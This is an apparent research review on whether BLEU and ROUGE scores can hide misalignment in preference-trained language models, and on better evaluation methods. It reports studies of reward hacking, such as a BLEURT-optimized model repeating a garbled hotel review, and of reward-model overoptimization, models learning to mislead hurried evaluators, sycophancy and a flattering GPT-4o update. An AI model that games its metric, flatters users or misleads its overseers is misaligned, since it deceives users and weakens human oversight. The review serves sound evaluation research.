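| GPT-4 | 79.12 | 90.34 | 61.33 | 87.98 | 87.43 | 56.94 |
| Tower 13B | 69.12 | 89.33 | 59.86 | 86.53 | 86.55 | 54.15 |
| Tower 7B | 68.66 | 88.77 | 58.87 | 83.32 | 85.32 | 52.25 |
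| ALMA-13B-R | 66.02 | 89.43 | 58.79 | 84.96 | 87.27 | 47.57 |

XCOMET, which helped label ALMA-13B-R's training pairs, ranks that model above Tower 13B in both directions, but both linguists ranked it below. MetricX wasn't used for the labelling, yet out of English it scored ALMA-13B-R best of the five systems, ahead of GPT-4. One would expect this if preference tuning causes interference that spreads to related metrics. ChrF ranks the systems in the same order as the Chinese-to-English linguist, but for German it places ALMA-13B-R far behind Tower 7B, although that pair's linguist rated ALMA-13B-R slightly higher. With one linguist per language pair and no significant differences for German, the table is only suggestive. It doesn't contradict the earlier human result, since a model can improve on its starting point and still be worse than its scores imply.

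### Damage or freer wording?

A fall in BLEU after metric-based tuning can mean that the translations have become worse or only that they use different words. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a clear case of worse translations. They further trained ordinary translation models with a method that makes high-scoring candidates more probable, using a different metric each time. When they targeted BLEURT for English to German, BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero. The model tended to write a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff, regardless of the source text. Two versions of this review made up 1,075 of about 3,000 test translations. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a".

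The training data contained many hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce similar sentences, and BLEURT failed to penalize them. The collapse showed immediately in the BLEU scores, but COMET scores also turned sharply negative, so another learned metric would have revealed it just as well in this case.

When COMET was the target, COMET scores rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 15%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had moved towards translations that were close to the reference in meaning but not in wording. This is plausible because most of the other learned metrics also rose, but those metrics may share COMET's errors, and nobody rated the translations. CPO's BLEU also fell by an average of 15% in translation out of English, so the cause of a moderate fall cannot be inferred from its size.

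Two checks helped with the extreme case. The first was the entropy of the sentence frequencies, which Yan and colleagues used to measure how varied the outputs were. The references scored 11.55 bits, about the maximum for a test set in which every sentence is different. The BLEURT-trained model scored 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. The second was training on BLEURT and BERTScore together, which restored the variety and still improved scores on the other learned metrics. Matching words to the reference seems to have kept the model on the subject, even though it is a poor target by itself.

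These risks remain in recent work. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects faulty translations that MetricX scores highly and reports that they lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues train a model to produce in one attempt what MBR decoding would select. The model generates a group of candidates, and each candidate's reward is its average BLEURT similarity to the group. The reward doesn't depend on the source, so a group that agreed on an irrelevant sentence could score well.

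Ichihara and colleagues evaluated the translations with COMET because it was not used in training. Their best version raised the COMET score from 0.616 to 0.748, compared with 0.711 for actual MBR decoding. That score would have revealed a collapse into hotel reviews, but not a subtler bias shared by BLEURT and COMET. For summaries, they used ROUGE as the outside check. It rose from 0.362 to 0.416 with a Llama model but barely changed with a Mistral model (0.231 to 0.232). A rise in a metric that training did not target, and whose errors differ from the target's, is fairly good evidence that the gain isn't just an exploit of BLEURT, but not that people prefer the summaries. The study included no human evaluation.

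Preference tuning can also make a model's wording freer and its output less accurate at the same time. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tuned Amazon's English-to-Hindi translation on human corrections of an older system's output. They rejected BLEU because it lowers the score of a correct conversational translation when the human correction is worded differently. Professional translators then checked 2,000 segments for seven kinds of fault. The share that passed every check rose by 13.8 percentage points and the share that passed on style rose by 15.9, but the share that passed on accuracy fell by 3.5. Both the change in style and the loss of accuracy could have lowered BLEU, so a lower score could not have distinguished them.

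## Does the practice hide misalignment?

Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the people a system serves want. The standard has to be what they would say after checking the facts, rather than their recorded preferences, because a rater in a hurry may prefer a confident falsehood. An overlap score hides misalignment if a system gets worse by that standard, its score stays level or rises, and someone concludes from the score that the system is fine.

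A system can easily get worse in some respect without its score showing it. In the study by Wu and colleagues, ROUGE scores did not reflect the more rambling answers that an ordinary preference reward produced, but people also checked the answers, so the scores misled nobody. It is much harder to establish whether a score misleads researchers, because that depends on what else they look at.

### Invented facts

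ROUGE compares a summary with the reference and not with the article, so it cannot directly detect an invented fact. To measure how much this matters, Maynez and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, along with the journalists' own introductory sentences, which serve as the references. Three trained annotators marked any words the article did not support. Annotators then used Wikipedia or Google to check whether the systems' additions were true anyway.

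| Source of the summary | ROUGE-1 | Summaries with unsupported content | Fully supported, or true anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 30.01 | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 30.89 | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.28 | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 38.42 | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| Journalists (the references) | – | 76.9% | – |

In ROUGE's favor, the system with by far the highest score also had the fewest unsupported summaries and the most true ones. Among the other three, a higher score went with more unsupported content, but the differences between their ROUGE scores were not statistically significant. The team warns against relying on ROUGE, but it left a fifth system, based on GPT, out of the human study because of its poor automatic scores, including a ROUGE score of only 21.82.

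For individual summaries, the rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. It was 0.43 for a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. If the scores were normally distributed, ROUGE-1 would rank the more faithful of two summaries higher about 57% of the time, and the model would do so about 65% of the time. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites the study as showing that ROUGE does not correlate with faithfulness at all. That claim is too strong, because a correlation of 0.16 across about 2,000 summaries is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance.

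Part of the problem is that more than three quarters of the references contain information missing from the article, usually because the journalist knew more than the article included. One reference dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year that doesn't appear in the article, so a system that guesses the year correctly gains a matching word. Another summary of the same article named a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, and the wrong surname lowers the ROUGE score no more than a harmless synonym would. A system trained on such references learns to add details without having the journalist's knowledge. Annotators unanimously judged the additions true in only about one in ten of BertS2S's unsupported summaries.

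Short factual questions should suit ROUGE better, because they usually have one right answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined how researchers test hallucination detectors, which try to flag false answers from signs such as the model's uncertainty. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers are false, and researchers often count an answer as false if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3. The study replaced those labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and measured the detectors again using AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random true one. A detector that guesses would have an AUROC of 0.5.

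The largest change was for a detector that uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to its own words. On one dataset of Mistral 7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower score; relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing. All six detectors did worse on average with Mistral's answers, while with Llama's answers three did slightly better and three did worse.

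ROUGE mostly erred by labeling true answers as false. People checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were actually false, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini flagged. The arithmetic of ROUGE-L explains much of this. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, recall is 1, precision is 1 ÷ n, and the F1 score is 2 ÷ (n + 1), which drops below 0.3 once the answer has six words. A correct answer in a full sentence can therefore count as a hallucination. Some detectors also respond strongly to length, so they agreed with ROUGE because of how long the answers were rather than whether they were true.

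The fixed cut-off probably caused more errors than the metric itself. When used to rank answers, ROUGE put a true answer above a false one 88% of the time for Llama and 83% for Mistral, judged by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. That was better than BLEU, BERTScore and two metrics meant to detect factual errors.

### Harmful replies, flattery and padding

Whether a harmful reply gets a low overlap score depends on the reference. If the reference is a refusal, a reply that complies with the harmful request will usually share few words with it, but a differently worded refusal may also share few, as the PRO results on harmlessness suggest. If the reference is a reply that complies, the metric gives higher scores to replies that also comply.

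The second case is a real possibility, because developers don't always ask for harmless answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model offered tips.

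The same paper shows that a score on ordinary tasks reveals little about harm. The largest InstructGPT model scored 0.220 on ROUGE-L for summaries, up from 0.196 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, the average toxicity of its output rose from 0.285 to 0.400. Such output might satisfy the user who asked for it, but not the people it insults. ROUGE on news summaries or Reddit posts could not have detected this change, but the paper did not hide it, since it reported both results.

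Flattery is hard to detect because it depends on what the user believes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The PRO experiments took their references from that dataset, so agreeing with the user may have raised BLEU scores.

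A test that scores only a model's first answer can miss sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?", which adds no new information, changed models' answers in 4 to 11% of cases. Two models that give the same first answers get the same BLEU score, even if one abandons correct answers when challenged. Human ratings of the first answers would miss this too, so the problem comes more from testing only one answer than from measuring word overlap.

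Padding is easier to catch, at least when the score includes precision. If an answer matches the reference exactly, repeating it leaves recall at 1 but halves precision, so ROUGE-1 F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. A score based only on recall would not change. Padding can even raise the BLEU score of an output that is shorter than the reference. Suppose a five-word output matches five consecutive words of a ten-word reference. The brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score to 0.37. Adding five meaningless words raises the score to 0.39, because removing the penalty outweighs the loss of precision.

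Reward models can also be poor at penalizing padding. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of summaries, one the title of a Reddit post and the other the same title repeated twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the plain title higher 85% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 58% of the time.

### When a falling score looks like harm

Relying on overlap scores can also make a better model look worse. Ouyang and colleagues reported an alignment tax on several public benchmarks, where GPT-3 scored lower after preference training. To reduce it, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. This adds a term to the quantity that training maximizes:

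γ × log π(x), averaged over texts x from the original training data

Setting γ to 27.8 rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The table gives results for the largest models, with no examples in the prompt. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the expected one.

| Task | Type of score | GPT-3 | After preference training | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
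| French to English | BLEU | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Reading questions (SQuADv2) | F1 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | F1 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Questions in a dialogue (QuAC) | F1 | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| Summaries | ROUGE-L | 19.6 | 22.7 | 22.0 |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | Multiple choice | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | Multiple choice | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
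| Positive or negative? (SST) | Multiple choice | 89.8 | 92.0 | 90.0 |

The remedy recovered about 10 of the 15 BLEU points lost. It worked less well on DROP, but GPT-3's score there had fallen to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning alone, so preference training may not have caused most of the loss. The team also tried a stronger KL penalty on a smaller model. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty did not restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

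The largest losses in the table are all on tasks scored by word overlap. When the model only had to choose among given options, its results fell less or rose. This pattern would be expected if training had changed the model's style, making its answers wordier or freer. But it doesn't show how much of the BLEU loss was style and how much was lost ability, because writing a translation requires abilities that choosing an option does not.

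The output format could also have lowered the scores. The test kept only the text before the first line break, so if a model began with a remark on its own line, its translation would have been discarded. Examples in the prompt should reduce such problems by showing the model the expected format. With 15 examples, the gap between GPT-3 and the preference-trained model shrank from 9.8 BLEU points to 5.5 at 6 billion parameters, but only from 14.8 to 13.4 at 175 billion. Format seems to explain a good part of the loss for the medium-sized model but little of it for the largest.

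Freer wording might account for some of the remaining 13 points, but 13 points is more than four times the gap at which Lavie and colleagues would expect people to confirm a difference with 80% confidence. Although their estimate comes from ordinary translation systems, a gap this large probably means the translations got worse. Human ratings of the same translations would show by how much. With the original text mixed in, the gap was 4.6 points without examples and 3.2 with them, which could be mostly due to wording.

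A developer who judged success by BLEU would have rejected a model that was better in other ways. The model whose BLEU fell by 15 points improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one standard prompt, the share of its answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%. Raters preferred the final InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

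### Preferences can mislead too

A defender of overlap metrics can reply that human preferences are also unreliable, and that researchers need some check on them. Good evidence supports the first claim.

One problem is over-optimization. The damaged summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published came from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, far beyond the 14 to 18 of their final models. To study the effect without paying for huge numbers of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they chose the best of N responses,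 the large model's score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model's size and training data. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4 the entire gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

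Gao and colleagues point out that random error in the smaller reward model would slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. The reversal therefore suggests that the reward model makes systematic errors on unusual outputs. The "truth" in this experiment is itself a model's score, but Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern in people's judgements. The pattern also appears in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits GPT-4's judgements of models trained with these methods, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

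Human raters may still notice when a model has been over-optimized against a reward model. A more serious problem is a model that learns to fool the raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claimed to have found this. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after preference training, although correctness had barely improved. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

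Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right. The model in training received stories cut so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, though their paper doesn't mention this. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%.

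They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that the original result is false in general. But the experiment now supports only the narrower claim that a model will learn to sound convincing if neither it nor its reward model can distinguish true from false, rather than the claim that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, but in a simulated marketplace the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

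Some ratings may not reflect a stable preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explain each choice. In 200 trials, the response they had chosen was secretly swapped for the one they had rejected before they explained their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but it doesn't show that the original choices were meaningless, because people can have a reason for choosing a text and then forget its wording.

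Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. Reversing half left no information about quality in the labels, and using the resulting reward model to choose the best of 64 responses worked no better than choosing at random. Yet the score it gave the chosen response rose steadily as the number of candidates increased. Its scores also correlated more strongly with response length than those of a reward model trained on the original labels.

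Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Preferences are least stable for judgements about values, such as harm or political neutrality, which a reference text is also least likely to settle.

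### Could overlap metrics be the independent check?

These failures are a good reason to want a measure that does not depend on raters' approval. BLEU and ROUGE give the same result every time, and a confident tone does not raise the score unless the reference has it too. But a useful check on raters must also make different mistakes from theirs and provide enough information about what they miss.

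Whether the first requirement is met depends on the references. Chosen responses already contain the raters' biases, and even independently written texts can have faults, as the BBC references do.

The second requirement is harder to meet. Wen and colleagues' story questions each had a known correct option, so counting correct choices showed that accuracy had not improved. A ROUGE score for the argument given with each choice would probably have added little, since a persuasive case for the wrong option mentions much the same characters and events as a sound case for the right one. On the BBC summaries, a model that compared each summary with its article measured faithfulness considerably better than ROUGE did.

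InstructGPT is the best example in favour of overlap metrics. Scores based on shared words revealed losses on reading questions and translation, and the team responded by mixing pretraining text into the preference training. Raters' preferences hardly changed as a result, so preference ratings alone would probably not have revealed the problem. The metrics were useful because they covered tasks that were outside the preference training and that allow little variation in the answer. The same scores would have been much harder to interpret for open-ended conversations.

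### Has a misaligned system passed because of its score?

None of the studies discussed here documents a case of developers approving a misaligned system because of a good BLEU or ROUGE score. They do show that ROUGE is weakly related to the truth of a summary, and that a score on neutral questions cannot show whether a model gives way under pressure or helps with a harmful request.

The best-known release of a misaligned preference-trained system in these sources is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered users so much that it became unreliable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes the release but does not connect it with an overlap metric. Hallucination detectors are a closer example, because ROUGE made these safety tools look better than they were. But it inflated the results of the detectors,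 not of the models whose answers they checked.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the practice is safe. A team that measures only BLEU or ROUGE could easily miss invented facts or flattery because it has no data that would reveal them. For instance, Yu, Qiu and Fu's overlap scores don't show that their model was misaligned, but couldn't have ruled it out.

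## What evaluation would give independent evidence?

To find out whether preference training worked, a team needs a test whose mistakes differ from those the training may have exploited. Every available test shares something with the training, but some share much less than others.

| Evidence | What it usually shares with preference training |
|---|---|
| Score of the reward model used in training | All of that model's errors |
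| BLEU or ROUGE against chosen responses | The raters' tastes and mistakes |
| Held-out reward model | Similar raters, a similar base model, often a bias towards length |
| LLM judge | Sometimes the preference labels themselves, often a bias towards familiar wording |
| Fresh human comparisons | Weaknesses common to most hurried readers |
| Verified facts, program tests, user outcomes | Little, unless the reward included the same checks |

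### Fresh human comparisons

The most direct test of preference is to have new raters compare two models' outputs without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose the new model would win 55% of such comparisons in the long run. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05 ]² ≈ 780

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 0.05 is the gap between 55% and an even split. A 60% win rate would need only about 195. These numbers exclude ties. In the PRO study, people called more than half of the pairs ties, and at that rate a team would need almost 1,800 pairs.

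*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 recent papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. None of the papers chose its sample size with a power calculation like the one above, and only 9% reported statistical measures. Among papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170 outputs. If those were 170 pairwise comparisons, the chance of detecting a 55% win rate would be about 25%, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the two systems are equally good.

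Many papers also leave out details that readers need to interpret the ratings. Of the 284, 15% gave no sample size, 23% did not say how many people rated the texts, and only about half included the raters' instructions. The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for, even though they counted any mention of a detail. They propose a short model paragraph for reporting such studies, using their own study as the example. That paragraph gives the annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but the main text gives 81%.

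### Held-out reward models

A held-out reward model is one that played no part in training the language model. If it learned from different preference pairs than the reward model used in training, it should not repeat errors caused by individual mislabelled pairs in that model's data. But, like related translation metrics, the two reward models may still share errors, such as a bias towards longer answers. A team can measure this by collecting new human comparisons and checking whether the two reward models tend to be wrong on the same ones.

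In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied which reward models lead to outputs that people prefer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the responses, and for each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the chosen response in that model's dataset. The team trained a copy of Llama on each dataset with DPO and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes on them and three unaltered models.

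The best copy scored 1216 and the original Llama 1178. On the Arena's usual scale, that gap means a win rate of about 55%, so detecting a real improvement can realistically take 780 comparisons. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, although the team had picked popular reward models that did well on the established benchmark RewardBench. Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the users' verdicts.

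The best predictor of results after training was a reward model's pairwise agreement with people on a separate set of 16,038 votes, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots predicted almost nothing. With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team had tried many possible predictors. The experiment tested reward models as a source of training labels, which differs from using them to judge a finished model.

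The agreement figures are more relevant for that job. The best of the nine reward models agreed with users on 66.6% of pairs, a likelihood ratio of 2, which makes it useful but far from a substitute for people. Agreement with users also doesn't guarantee that a reward model can recognize a correct answer. InternLM2-7B scored the working program higher than the faulty one in only 44% of pairs on a coding test, yet the copy of Llama trained on its labels came third of the nine in the users' votes.

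### LLM judges

LLM judges appeared in 46% of text-generation papers in 2025, but Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of that year's papers explicitly checked the judge against human judgments, or roughly one in three of the papers that used one. These checks support LLM judges most strongly on overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlations between LLM and human judgments were around 0.4 or lower.

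Checks of judges against human ratings can also be flawed. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that tested judges against SummEval's human ratings of fluency. Only one gave the judge the definition of fluency that the human raters used, and the studies' rating scales differed from the original.

A judge may also favour its own outputs, which is called self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by collecting human ratings of more than 5,000 responses from nine models and fitting the equation

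judge's score = judge's general leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own outputs + bonus for outputs from the same family

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own outputs a bonus, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The bonuses were comparable to a difference of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could change a ranking because most of the average scores fell between 0.9 and 1.

Model judges also favor responses from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare responses they had not written. A response got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Controlling for blind human verdicts on the same pairs did not reduce the effect. Familiar wording may explain much of it, since the judges assigned about twice the probability per token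 to text from their own family. Swapping the order of the two responses also changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. The judges were 2024 models, and current ones may be more consistent.

Newer models still show self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. On a medical benchmark without verifiable answers, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias on verifiable instructions but did not remove it.

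Choosing a stronger LLM judge may not reduce self-preference bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased, although the study relied on two other LLM judges to decide which responses were equally good.

Hiding authorship seems to reduce LLM judges' self-preference much less for generated text than for selections. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges rated selections, and their self-preference disappeared when they did not know whose selection they were rating. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used generated text, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges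 did, and revealing the authors' names reduced the bias by only about 8%. Judges may favour their own generated text because its wording is familiar, even when no name is attached.

The most serious problem for preference training is a judge that has also influenced the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small model on responses written by different large models, then had those large models judge the copies against each other. Their leakage score measures how much higher a copy's win rate is with the judge that wrote its training responses than its average over the two judges, relative to that average. If a copy wins 60% with its own judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50.

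The leakage score was 23.6% for Mistral 7B trained on responses from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5. It was 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4%, when GPT-4o and Gemini instead labelled preference pairs for DPO. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, but it could also arise because GPT-4o and Gemini wrote the training texts in the first case and only labelled pairs in the second. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage with each other's copies, perhaps because their preferences are similar.

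Even 5% leakage matters when the improved model's true win rate is 55%. If GPT-4o labels the pairs and then judges the result, the evaluation looks independent but is circular in much the same way as reporting the training reward. The judges could not reliably recognize answers from copies of themselves, so asking them to be impartial is unlikely to help.

A team should choose a judge model from a family that neither wrote nor labelled the training data, show it every pair of outputs in both orders, and compare its verdicts with human judgments on the systems under test rather than on an older dataset. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) provides 45 questions for planning and reporting such an evaluation, including which judges and prompts the team tried and what the team's criteria miss.

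### Checking facts and outcomes

Some tests depend much less on anyone's taste. A program can run the model's code or compare its answer with a known solution. Readers can mark the statements in a summary that the article doesn't support, much as professional translators mark errors in translations. A company can measure whether customers solved their problem after talking to a chatbot. These tests cover only part of what people want, and they lose their independence if the training reward included the same checks. But they can show that a model has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

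Another option is to measure how much work an output leaves for its user. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) asked crowd workers to rate summaries from 1 to 3 and also to edit them until they read well. Disagreement between workers about the same summary produced as much variance as real differences between summaries in the overall ratings, but only 0.36 times as much in the amount of editing.

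Editing costs more than rating for the same precision, though. In units of the variance between summaries, a single rating of a new summary has a variance of 2 and a single edit has a variance of 1.36, so an edit is worth about 1.5 ratings. An edit cost $0.40 and a rating $0.15. The best reason to use editing is that it measures something concrete.

### Using a weak metric without trusting it

Chaganty and colleagues also showed how to use a metric such as ROUGE without accepting its verdict. A team computes the metric on a large set of outputs and has people rate a random sample of them. By chance, the sample may contain outputs that score higher than average on the metric. If higher scores tend to go with higher ratings, the sample's average rating is probably a little too high, and the team can correct for this:

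estimate = average over the sample of ( y − αg )

Here y is the human rating and g is the metric's score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the whole set. The weight α is the covariance between g and the ratings. Statisticians call g a control variate. Suppose the sample's average g is 0.1 and α is 0.2. The correction then lowers the average rating by 0.02. If the metric is useless, α is close to 0 and the estimate is just the average human rating. A biased metric doesn't bias the result, because g averages 0 over the whole set whatever it measures. (Estimating α from the same sample adds a small bias, which soon becomes negligible as the sample grows.)

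With a correlation of ρ between the metric and the true average ratings, the number of human labels needed falls by a factor of 1 − ρ². When raters are noisy, with γ as the ratio of their variance to the variance between outputs, the factor is

(1 − ρ² + γ) ÷ (1 + γ)

| Correlation | Labels saved, no rater noise | Labels saved, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 24.5% |
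| 1.0 | 100% | 50% |

In their experiments on summaries and question answering, Chaganty and colleagues reduced the number of labels they needed by only 7 to 13%. They proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee a larger reduction from the same information.

The savings are even smaller for ROUGE in pairwise comparisons. If a metric agrees with people on a fraction p of pairs, and each system wins about half the time, the correlation between their choices is 2p − 1. ROUGE agreed with people on 57% of pairs of the supervised models' summaries, so the correlation is 0.14 and ROUGE would save 2%, or about 15 of the 780 comparisons. The best panel of LLM judges in the study by Frick and colleagues agreed with users 68.6% of the time, which would save about 14%, or 110 comparisons.

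Prediction-powered inference is a later, more general form of this method. The basic version averages a model's predicted ratings over all the outputs, then adds the average difference (human minus predicted) in the human-rated sample. The same approach works for other quantities, such as regression coefficients. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend making the correction separately for outputs from the judge's own family, where its errors are likely to differ. A team can therefore use a biased judge to reduce the cost of human evaluation and still correct for the bias.

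### Reasons to keep cheap metrics

Cost is the obvious reason to use BLEU and ROUGE, which are almost free, instead of human ratings. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 for two LLM judges to score 2,000 responses and estimated that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that human rate per item, 780 comparisons would cost about $2,000 to $3,000, which is affordable for a final result but not for every version of a model during development.

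Overlap metrics are easier to reproduce than LLM judges. By the time Li and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment on preference leakage, Gemini 1.5 was no longer available and they had to use another judge. A BLEU score from 2018 can still be reproduced if the paper gives the outputs, references and software settings.

Overlap metrics are easiest to justify in languages with few raters and little data for testing judges. Eigler and colleagues note that most datasets with human ratings are in English. In their tests across several languages, BLEU correlated poorly with human judgements, while chrF was much more consistent and often matched learned metrics. ROUGE's standard software discards Cyrillic letters, so it failed on Ukrainian text. Where raters and data are scarce, chrF may be the best practical measure for routine use, but a major claim still needs at least a small human study.

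### A protocol for a DPO-trained summarizer

Suppose a team has used DPO to train a news summarizer and wants to claim that it serves readers better. Before looking at any results, the team should write down that claim, the smallest gain worth reporting (say, a 55% win rate), the sampling temperature and the analysis plan. The temperature matters because changing it reversed the ROUGE result in OpenAI's experiments.

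The new model needs to be compared with both the model it started from and a copy of that starting model given further supervised training on the chosen summaries. The second comparison shows whether the gain comes from the preference signal or just from more training on good examples.

The team then collects about 1,000 articles published after the training data. New raters read each article and choose between two unlabelled summaries in random order. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, 800 decisive ones remain per opponent. Most pairs need only one rating, because rating a new pair adds more information than rating the same pair again. About 100 pairs should still get a second rating to measure agreement. An LLM judge from an unrelated family can score these pairs and several thousand more, and its scores can be used as a control variate.

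Separate checkers mark unsupported statements in summaries by the new model and its starting model. If the two models have the same share of summaries with such a statement, and on a fifth of the articles only one of the two summaries has one, checking about 500 articles gives an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points in that share.

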